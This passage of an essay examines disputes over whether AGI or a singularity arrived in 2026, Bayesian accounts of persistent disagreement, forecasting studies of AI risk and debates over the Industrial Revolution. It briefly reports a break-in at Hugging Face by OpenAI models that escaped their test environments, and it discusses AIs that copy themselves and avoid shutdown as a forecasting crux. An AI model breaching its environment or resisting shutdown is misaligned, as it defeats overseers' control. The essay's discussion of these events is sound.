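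Tim Maudlin's more fundamental objection is that good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person, who presumably produces them much as the observer would. His reason is that an enormous look-up table could store a good reply to every possible message, and nobody would call it intelligent. If the word "intelligent" is ruled out, part of his objection remains as a factual question about whether models reach their answers by methods that will also work on unfamiliar problems. Maudlin would probably say that this leaves out the main point, since he denies that intelligence is just a matter of behaviour. If "intelligence" is one of the rare words too basic to replace, Chalmers's test cannot show that this dispute is only about words.

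Those who said AGI had arrived also agreed less than they seemed to. Agüera y Arcas announced it in 2023, based on much weaker models. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Huang had already declared it once in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents. Neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test in September, so it is unclear what evidence could have proved either wrong.

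### What is left without the word "singularity"

In a 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman described a gradual transformation in which each new ability soon becomes routine, whereas Ray Kurzweil's singularity is an unmistakable break. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus considers several other meanings and finds that none applies. He writes that people have not merged with machines or entered an age of abundance, that they can still switch AI off, and that companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring again. These claims could all be true without contradicting Altman's gentle version.

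The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers another meaning, comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which a falling traveller crosses without noticing anything. If the word means that, the normality of daily life is not evidence for or against a singularity.

The dispute about the Hugging Face break-in is partly about the meaning of "singularity". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. The OpenAI models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Nobody seems to deny these facts. But the cause of the break-in is still a factual question. If Jon Crowcroft is right that the fault lay in badly built test environments, competent engineers can prevent a repeat. If the models' skill was the main cause, more capable models may escape from better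 environments too.

Once the disputed word is removed, some people who seemed to agree turn out to disagree, and vice versa. Live Science lists Hassabis among those who think the singularity is in its early stages, but Todd reports that Hassabis said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. Marcus, who rejected Altman's claim outright, called Hassabis's "foothills" wording "safer". Huang dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up" in the summer and announced AGI in September, which is consistent if the two words mean different things.

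Other disputes about the singularity concern facts. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (Van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who agree on the test but disagree about whether AI has met it.

### How GPT-6 Astra did on the proposed tests

The AGI Society, a research association, responded to Huang and Brockman by comparing Astra with the tests researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The proposals range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, to the Wozniak coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For the imitation game, the comparison relies on earlier GPT models, and some other proposed abilities have not been tested directly on Astra.

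Astra's benchmark scores were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. The AGI Society also warns against adding together the abilities of different systems. Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Outside experts had not yet scrutinised it when the comparison came out. OpenAI said a more capable internal model had produced the proposed proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it.

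The most disputed result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players must work out the controls and the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software around the model, and 99.9% with another. In the standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over between steps. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The two scores come from different settings for how hard the model reasons, but at the highest setting the scores were still 62.7% and 98.6%.

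The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one the benchmark supports. The dispute is largely about what counts as "the model". ARC Prize explains that the standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. Both scores are accurate, but they measure different things. In the spring, Todd considered the argument that models were already intelligent enough for AGI and lacked only the right software around them. Todd replied that if nobody had built that software, AGI had not arrived, but somebody has since built it for these games.

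With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. It still declined to call Astra AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

These results made one of the sceptics' best examples out of date. In an article about the July claims, Live Science contrasted AI's top score of 30.2% on the ARC test with nearly 100% for people. About six weeks later, even Astra's lower score was twice as high. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%. Todd had also written that the best models could not beat a children's Pokémon game and were weaker than experts at original research. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026),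 by the end of July GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Todd may still have been right about the spring models, but these examples do not apply to their successors.

Marcus prefers a different test. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, chose ten tasks at three levels of difficulty:

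| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write engaging and accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

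If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. However, an AI could be general and still fall short of eight. A person who could do everything in the first two rows would score only six, although nobody would doubt that person's general intelligence.

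Marcus counted "no more than two" successes in July. That was a reasonable argument against Altman and Musk if the singularity requires machines that surpass the best people. It is weaker against AGI, and Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The count may also be out of date, because Astra's game results are relevant to the video-game task and its work on Navier–Stokes is relevant to the proof task. Neither result meets the terms of the bet, which require success at almost any new game and correct translations of all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

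### The disagreements that remain

If everyone defined their terms, people would still disagree about how reliable AI is. Chen and colleagues point out that people also misremember and make confident mistakes, so errors do not rule out general intelligence. This answers a question about what "general intelligence" means, but an employer still needs to know how often a system fails and whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Todd considered models worse than almost all people at judging their own confidence.

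Breadth is also still in dispute. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales offered to eat his hat if researchers could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. This is a good way to disagree, because anyone can test his claim without deciding what AGI means. Anil Seth similarly said in July that models were very good at coding and mathematical proofs but weaker at common sense. Bostrom's main reservation is that models do not keep learning. He compares working with one to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

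The dispute over whether AGI must be able to do physical tasks is partly about words and partly about facts. Chen and colleagues exclude such tasks, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose disability did not reduce his intelligence. Marcus and Brundage excluded them so that their bet would not depend on progress in hardware. The coffee test, by contrast, consists almost entirely of physical tasks. People can settle the definition by agreeing to say "AGI without a body", but whether a robot can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen is still a question of fact, and the answer matters a great deal to people who cook for a living.

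The largest remaining disagreement is about what comes next, which no definition can settle. Marcus thinks superintelligence is unlikely this decade. Todd put the chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029 at about 25%. Even Crowcroft, who called the singularity claims nonsense, told Live Science that AI systems which improve mainly by coding and optimising themselves were "slowly arriving", but he compared this to older tools that programmers use to build better tools. Bostrom sees "first stirrings" of self-improvement. They may disagree less about what is happening now than about where it will lead.

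### Who may use the word, and who gains

Some people care about the word for good reasons. Marcus accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", objecting to who decides as well as to the verdict. Todd worries that if people hear that AGI has arrived while life goes on as usual, they will conclude that AGI is not very important and be unprepared for far more capable systems. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks why OpenAI's definition should make economic value the threshold for intelligence, when it leaves out care and ethical judgement. These disputes would remain even if everyone agreed about what Astra can do. The word has also mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

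Where nothing of this kind is at stake, Chalmers recommends asking what people want a concept for and then finding out what fits that purpose. Todd does much the same by replacing "AGI" with narrower milestones, such as AI that can automate coding, AI research or most remote work. People who disagree about one of these milestones at least know what evidence to look for.

Several speakers had a commercial interest in their claims, which is a reason to check them. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Huang promised 400,000 more in his announcement. Some checks have supported the speakers' claims. Brockman boasted that Astra had mastered ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's own tests support this for one of the two harnesses. But The Next Web reports that a Fortune journalist compared archived copies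 of OpenAI's launch page and found five altered figures. Astra's stated hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, had changed from 4.2% to 2% and back.

The people and companies in this dispute have different interests. Chen and colleagues argue that commercial pressure can also make the standard for AGI too high, because companies want perfect reliability from machines and do not expect it from people. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic to protect, but little money at stake in his bet with Brundage, since each has promised to donate the same amount whoever wins. Nvidia stood to gain from Huang's announcement whether it was true or false, so the gain is not evidence either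 way.

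## Why the same evidence can leave people in disagreement

Two people can agree on what they mean by a technological transition, read the same reports and still disagree about whether one is under way. Chalmers's test would confirm that they disagree about facts. This doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is ignorant or unreasonable, although a well-known theorem seems at first to suggest that it does.

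### Aumann's theorem

Bayes's rule is the standard account of how evidence should change someone's mind. It multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To apply the rule, a person needs starting probabilities, which statisticians call a prior.

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition, because each person has to know both probabilities, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Surprisingly, the result holds even if the two people have seen different evidence and haven't shown it to each other.

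To prove this, suppose Dora and Emil start from the same prior, and it is common knowledge that she puts the chance of a transition at 70% and he puts it at 40%. Consider every situation that is still possible given their common knowledge. Dora's probability must be 70% in each one, whatever private evidence she has in it, because otherwise her 70% would not be common knowledge. Someone who started from the shared prior and knew only the common knowledge would average over these situations, and so would also say 70%. By the same argument about Emil, this person would say 40%. One person can't hold both probabilities, so Dora and Emil's disagreement can't be common knowledge.

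Stating an opinion can reveal the evidence behind it. For example, Dora and Emil both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a transition is under way, and each privately examines one company's records. A positive finding is three times as likely if a transition is under way, and a negative one is three times as likely if it is not. Dora's finding is positive, so she moves to 75%. Emil's is negative, so he moves to 25%. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other found, and both return to 50%. If both findings had been positive, both would have announced 75% and then moved to 90%, even though they already agreed.

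If two people keep disagreeing openly, at least one of Aumann's conditions has failed, and in disputes about AI several usually have. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* singles out the assumption of identical priors as problematic, and adds that people may find it hard to make their honest estimates common knowledge. Jensen Huang's post about AGI contained no probability, and readers who took it for marketing did not learn what he believed. Even the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage reveals little about what Marcus believed. Brundage gave odds of ten to one, which makes financial sense only for someone who thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of succeeding. Marcus's side makes financial sense at any probability below that, so the bet does not show whether he thought the chance was 5% or 85%.

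### One benchmark, two readings

Suppose now that Dora and Emil have no private evidence, and both start out 50% confident that a transition is under way. They then see AI models saturate a benchmark, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that the test is no longer useful for comparing good models. Dora thinks this is three times as likely if a transition is under way as if one isn't. Emil thinks it is equally likely either way, because companies train their models for well-known tests regardless.

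Dora's odds are 3 to 1 (75%) after one such result, 9 to 1 (90%) after two independent results, and 27 to 1 (96%) after three. Emil multiplies his odds by 1 each time, so he stays at 50%. Both have followed Bayes's rule. Aumann's theorem does not apply because their priors differ. They initially gave the transition the same chance, but a prior also includes beliefs about how evidence relates to the claim, and they disagree about that.

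Dora's 96% is open to question because it assumes a likelihood ratio of 3 and three independent results. With a ratio of 1.5, the same results would have taken her only to 77%. If one new training method saturated all three benchmarks, they amount to little more than a single result, and she should be nearer 75%. Emil's position is just as questionable, since a ratio of exactly 1 means that no number of saturated benchmarks could change his estimate.

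### When more data does not help

The statistician L. J. Savage argued in 1954 that someone who gives the truth any chance at all will eventually learn it from informative evidence, so two people who see the same evidence will end up agreeing however differently they began. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006), the economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz showed that this depends on knowing how to read the evidence. Two people will eventually agree if both are certain that the evidence points in the right direction, even if they are unsure how strongly. But if they cannot rule out any degree of reliability, including that the evidence points the wrong way, they may never agree, and more data can even push them further apart.

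Suppose an index of AI progress reads "fast" or "slow" each month. During a transition, it reads "fast" in 70% of months. Without a transition, it reads "fast" in 30% of months if it works properly and in 70% if it is flawed. After many years, 70% of the readings have been "fast". This rules out a working index with no transition, but it fits a transition and a flawed index with no transition equally well.

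| Observer | Chance of a transition at the start | Chance that the index is flawed if there is no transition | Chance of a transition after any number of further reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 50% | 10% | 91% |
| Emil | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Farah | 5% | 10% | 34% |

A thousand more years of reports would not change the last column. All three observers also give the same 70% chance of "fast" next month, so comparing the accuracy of their index forecasts can't settle the matter. They need a different kind of evidence, such as an audit of the index.

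In this example, people who trusted the index almost completely would end up almost in agreement, provided they gave a transition a reasonable chance at the start. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, proved that doubts about how to read the evidence, however small, can take a form that leaves two people in large and permanent disagreement. Each person can be nearly sure that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

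People can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they respond differently to surprises. Suppose Dora expects a transition to produce "fast" in 70% of months, while Emil expects 60%. The reports settle at 70%. Dora has seen what she expected and becomes almost certain that a transition is under way. Emil gave such a high rate a chance of only 1 in 1,000 if a transition was under way and 3 in 1,000 if not, because so many "fast" reports would make him suspect the index. His probability of a transition therefore falls from 50% to 25%, since only the ratio of the two chances matters. Small doubts can lead to large disagreements like this when the chance of a surprise shrinks slowly with its size, as in the Pareto distribution that economists often use for large fortunes. If it shrinks very fast, as in a normal distribution, small doubts lead to small disagreements.

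Acemoglu and colleagues give an example where this kind of suspicion is sensible. Inspectors who find nuclear residue at one site have strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. If they find it everywhere in the country, they should start to doubt their instruments. Similarly, a model that scores 90% on a difficult new test is impressive, but if a model scored 100% on every test on the day the test was published, people would wonder whether the answers had leaked.

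The 2016 paper also shows that two people's opinions can become very close, stay close for a long time and then separate. Early data give only a rough picture, which both people read in the same way, but the finer details that divide them become important later. Observers who agree today may therefore disagree in ten years.

These results show that people can reason well, see the same evidence and still disagree. They do not show that any actual dispute about AI arose in this way. In the 2006 model, Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that nobody changes their mind merely because someone else disagrees. Philosophers have debated at length whether people should.

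### Whether to move towards the other person's view

Philosophers mostly discuss disagreement between "peers", people who are equally competent to judge a question and have roughly the same evidence. In the standard example, from David Christensen, friends are splitting a restaurant bill. One calculates in her head that each owes $43, while another, who has been right just as often in the past, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

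In the simplest form of the equal weight view, peers should average their probabilities, so Dora at 96% and Emil at 50% should both move to 73%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a condition called independence, which requires people to have a reason for discounting a peer's opinion other than the disagreement itself. Dora may discount Emil's view because his earlier forecasts were poor, but not because she thinks a transition is obviously under way and anyone who denies it must be a poor judge.

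Averaging would not keep Dora and Emil in agreement for long, because it changes their conclusions but not how they read the evidence. If a fourth benchmark falls, Dora will go from 73% to 89% and Emil will stay at 73%. Brössel and Eder make the related criticism in *Disagreement* that defenders of the equal weight view usually ignore where a disagreement comes from. If two people have different evidence, they should pool it, and may then both become more confident than either was, as happened when Dora and Emil each had a positive finding. If they have the same evidence but reason from it differently, pooling will not help them agree.

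The steadfast view allows Dora and Emil to keep their opinions. Thomas Kelly, who defended it in 2005, argued that Emil's opinion is evidence about what the benchmarks show, but not further evidence about the transition. Emil formed his opinion from the benchmarks, so counting it as well would count them twice. Peter van Inwagen argued that people may have insights they cannot communicate. The usual reply is that the other person may have such insights too. Some philosophers also hold that the same evidence can make more than one opinion reasonable, in which case Dora need not think either of them has made a mistake.

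Kelly later proposed an intermediate position, the total evidence view, which treats a peer's opinion as one more piece of evidence to weigh. How far Dora should move then depends on how good her original reasons were. An advantage of this view is that it gives her a reason to re-examine the likelihood ratio. She could check whether earlier saturated benchmarks came before large changes in what AI could do at work. If they did not, she should move most of the way to Emil, and if they did, he should move towards her. But the view gives no general rule for how much weight a peer's opinion deserves.

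Real disputes about AI seldom involve known peers. An engineer at an AI company may have used models that outsiders have not seen, while an economic historian may know much more about how slowly earlier inventions spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if nobody has good reason to think either person is better placed to judge, both should still respond as they would to a peer. It also lists five things that the philosopher Alvin Goldman thought an outsider could use to choose between experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree, what third parties think of their expertise, their interests, and their record. The record is the weakest of these for a technological transition, since hardly anyone alive has judged more than one.

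Someone who has to act on a probability has a strong reason to move at least partway towards the other person's view, because a figure like Dora's 96% depends heavily on a ratio that she has largely guessed. The case for standing firm is stronger in research. Brössel and Eder note that the steadfast view makes it easier to explain why a variety of opinions helps science, since investigators are more likely to develop an unpopular idea fully if they do not keep compromising on it. Macaulay's 1830 vision of 1930, for example, would have been less accurate if he had compromised with Ricardo.

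### What Kuhn adds

Some disagreements are harder to resolve because the two sides share no principle fundamental enough to settle the question. Philosophers call these deep disagreements. A common example is a dispute over the age of the Earth between someone who relies on the Bible and someone who relies on geology. Each rejects a premise of any argument the other offers.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that during a scientific revolution, supporters of rival "paradigms" may describe the same observation differently and disagree about which problems matter. A paradigm is the framework of theories, methods and model solutions that scientists in a field normally share. In the 1770s, for example, Joseph Priestley collected a gas in which candles burned brightly and took it for air that had lost its phlogiston, the substance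 that chemists believed burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier came to see the same gas as a separate component of air and named it oxygen.

Much of this fits the Bayesian account. Brössel and Eder treat people who categorise the same experience differently as having different evidence. They cite pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver to see whether the chemical dioxin caused cancer, but classified the borderline samples differently because of their value judgements. Similarly, some commentators described the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as an escape by an AI, and others as a badly configured test. Bayes's rule takes the description of the evidence as given, so it can't determine which description to use. But both sides could accept a plainer description of the break-in and then argue about its cause. Kuhn's framework does not show that they couldn't understand each other.

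Kuhn's more important addition concerns explanations that nobody has thought of. Bayes's rule redistributes probability among the explanations a person is already considering and does not add new ones. However carefully Darwin updated, he would not have inferred a glacier in Cwm Idwal while he was choosing between other explanations. Observers of AI may likewise be dividing their confidence between "transition" and "hype" when nobody has yet proposed the best description. This gives both sides reason to be less sure, without favouring either.

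### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records, could persuade each other about threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants discussed their forecasts for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

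Critics suggested that the participants had not engaged with each other enough, so the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and moderated video calls. The researchers chose 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, and asked them for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024.

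| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
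| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

All the forecasts are medians. The debate accounted for little of even the small change in the forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

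The two groups agreed that very capable AI was coming but disagreed about what would follow. They had different priors because they had chosen different precedents. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted demonstrations of danger rather than long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

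Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The models in the Hugging Face break-in showed some of these skills, but OpenAI could still shut them down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to this question would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. This is partly because a consistent person's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so someone at 0.1% can see at most a one-in-ten chance of being at 1% or above in 2030.

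Other questions would have widened the gap. One was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would by 2030 halve their estimates of the risk. A concerned participant with an estimate of 30% would have dropped to 15% if they did and risen to about 34% if they did not. A sceptic at 0.0000001% would not have moved either way, because the sceptic did not regard the researchers' opinions as evidence.

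The result closest to the theorem about uncertain evidence concerned economic growth. Participants considered how their estimate of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, which would be a transition by almost anyone's standard. Ten said it would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. Some thought such growth would prove that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was on its way. Both camps were split, so the same growth could have moved participants' estimates in opposite directions.

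The study was small, and the researchers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so it does not show how the wider public or most AI researchers would respond. It was also about catastrophe, and people can agree that a transition is happening but disagree about whether it is dangerous. Participants who gave different probabilities did not always disagree about policy. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high".

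Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer another explanation for why disagreement persisted in the 2022 tournament. They think the participants' behaviour would be puzzling if they were careful Bayesians, but less so if they were seeking evidence to confirm their views, knowing that nobody would soon prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. This suggests that differences in priors and in reading the evidence do not fully explain the disagreement, though it does not show that the worried participants' forecasts were wrong.

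### Whether views have converged since

The 2023 debate took place just after the release of GPT-4, and some of the participants' expectations can now be checked against later events. In the 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

The institute now surveys a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In summer 2025 it asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, and in April and May 2026 it asked again. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update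 Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, because superforecasters moved further in the same direction. Both groups moved away from the public, and the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level, and 11% lowered them by more than one level.

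On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median forecast is that an AI will succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours in 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. All three groups expected the best model at the end of 2026 to handle tasks that take three to four hours at that success rate. Anthropic's Mythos had already reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

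This doesn't show that the two camps of 2023 have resolved their disagreement, because the panel is made up of different people and was asked different questions. People can also agree about how important AI will be and still disagree about whether it will do good. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

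The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms at least 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this agreement an 80% chance and, if it happens, expected it in 2050, when just under half of the panel could still disagree.

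## Whether a shared historical record is possible

Historians still disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution was a revolution, even though they have known what followed it for well over a century and have far more data than anyone had at the time. If people cannot tell in 2026 whether a technological transition is under way, later historians may not settle the question either.

### Chronicle and colligation

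A chronicle records what happened and when. It might include Richard Arkwright's 1769 patent for a spinning machine and James Watt's patent of the same year for a better steam engine. A historian who adds that both patents belonged to the Industrial Revolution does more than record events. The philosopher W. H. Walsh called this step "colligation", which means grouping separate events under one idea so that each makes sense as part of a larger process. Walsh thought every historian wants more than "a bare recital of unconnected facts", a phrase that *W. H. Walsh's philosophy of history* (2011) quotes from his 1951 book.

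Walsh borrowed the word "colligation" from William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science. Kuukkanen, in *Philosophy of History and Historiography*, illustrates Whewell's meaning with the idea of an ellipse, which connects the recorded positions of Mars. The ellipse also predicts where Mars will be next month, so astronomers can test it against a rival curve. The term "Industrial Revolution" gives no prediction so definite, and the events it covers do not have to resemble each other. The same is true of the "Thaw" in the Soviet Union after Stalin, which included the release of prisoners, looser censorship and better relations with Yugoslavia. This example comes from Namura (2020), *On the role of colligation in historical explanatory competition*.

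Historians therefore have to judge a colligation by other criteria, such as how much it covers. Namura imagines replacing "Industrial Revolution" with "Agricultural Revolution". The new name would be accurate, because British farms did produce more, but it would leave out the factories. Historians may also value coherence or originality, and two historians who agree on all the dates can still weigh these qualities differently.

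Philosophers disagree about what a successful colligation achieves. Realists think that the past contains processes such as the Industrial Revolution and that historians discover them. Constructivists think that historians create them by grouping events together, and that more than one such grouping will always fit the same events. A realist can treat agreement among independent historians as a sign that they have found something real, but Kuukkanen notes that groupthink or a lack of imagination can also produce agreement. So even if every textbook in 2060 has a chapter called "The AI Revolution", that alone will not show that an AI revolution occurred.

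People can agree on a chronicle and still dispute the larger story. Namura describes how the historians Robert Darnton and Roger Chartier both accept that illegal pamphlets mocking the king circulated widely in France before 1789. Darnton thinks the pamphlets helped turn people against the monarchy. Chartier thinks the pamphlets found readers because people's attitudes and reading habits had already changed. The Industrial Revolution is a harder case because historians have also disagreed about part of the chronicle.

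### From Toynbee to the growth estimates

Arnold Toynbee, a young Oxford economist, did most to establish the term "Industrial Revolution" in English. His lectures on the subject came out in 1884, the year after he died. He saw the change mainly as competition replacing older controls on trade and production, and he thought it was disastrous for workers. Riello and O'Brien place him first among a series of reforming writers who used the term for a dark age in working-class history.

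T. S. Ashton's *The Industrial Revolution, 1760–1830* (1948) interpreted much the same events in nearly the opposite way. Ashton credited a burst of invention with rescuing a growing population, and contrasted this with the hunger in India and China, where the population had grown without an industrial revolution. He warned readers not to overlook continuity with earlier centuries, but later historians associate him with the idea of a sudden break.

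In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole tried to measure the whole economy. Their figures supported a sudden break, with output per head growing more than three times as fast after 1785 as it had on average earlier in the century. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley reworked the estimates, and most of the acceleration disappeared. Wrigley gives the total growth under each set of estimates, and the other rows of this table follow from those totals.

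| | Deane and Cole (1962) | Crafts (1985) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output per head, 1760–1831 | 87% | 29% |
| Average growth per year | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Output per head in 1760, if 1831 = 100 | 53 | 78 |

The last row matters because estimates for the mid-nineteenth century hardly changed. If the economy grew more slowly towards the same end point, it must have started higher. Britain was therefore well ahead of most of Europe by 1760, and Wrigley concludes that historians need to look at earlier centuries to explain its lead. The revised estimates place much of Britain's success before the Industrial Revolution without reducing it overall.

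Estimates of industrial growth fell too. Komlos reports that the older figures for the late eighteenth century were well above 3% a year and the newer ones closer to 2%. They fell partly because of a decision about how much weight to give each industry. Harley found that from 1770 to 1815 cotton output rose by 2,200% and iron output by 350%, while most other industries grew by 40% to 200%. An earlier series by Walther Hoffmann had assumed that industries without records grew at the average rate of the rest, which in effect doubled the weights of cotton and iron from 6% to 12% each.

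To see how much this matters in a simplified case, suppose the weights are shares of industrial output in 1770, and every industry except cotton and iron doubled its output by 1815. A rise of 2,200% multiplies output by 23, and a rise of 350% multiplies it by 4.5.

| Weight of cotton and of iron | Industrial output in 1815, if 1770 = 1 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6% each | 0.06 × 23 + 0.06 × 4.5 + 0.88 × 2 = 3.41 | 2.8% |
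| 12% each | 0.12 × 23 + 0.12 × 4.5 + 0.76 × 2 = 4.82 | 3.6% |

The growth of cotton and iron is the same in both rows, yet total growth is more than a quarter faster in the second. Even a national growth rate, which a historical record might list as a simple fact, depends on judgements about how to combine figures for many industries.

### Why lower figures did not end the dispute

Rondo Cameron argued in 1982 that "Industrial Revolution" was a misnomer. He thought the change had been drawn-out, with no clear break in time or place, and that the term had no scientific standing. The new growth figures seemed to confirm his view.

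Crafts and Harley, who had produced those figures, did not draw Cameron's conclusion. In 1992 they agreed that British growth between 1750 and 1850 was unique in history up to that time, and denied only that it had jumped within a single generation. Komlos also rejects the argument that slow growth makes "Industrial Revolution" a misnomer. He argues that the economic change was abrupt on a scale of centuries, even if a political revolution may take only months, and that output had to grow faster than a population that was itself growing fast. Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, reasoned that without the Industrial Revolution British income per head might have been 20% lower in 1830 than in 1760. If so, the 29% rise, though small beside Deane and Cole's 87%, left people about 60% better off than they would otherwise have been.

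Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992), doubted the growth figures. Crafts had assumed that services grew no faster than industry, although transport, finance and the law were changing quickly. The estimates also left out industries such as glass, pottery and chemicals, and missed improvements in quality. Small new firms, where much of the innovation may have happened, often left no records. Berg and Hudson argued that nearly all of these errors made growth look too slow, so they would not cancel out.

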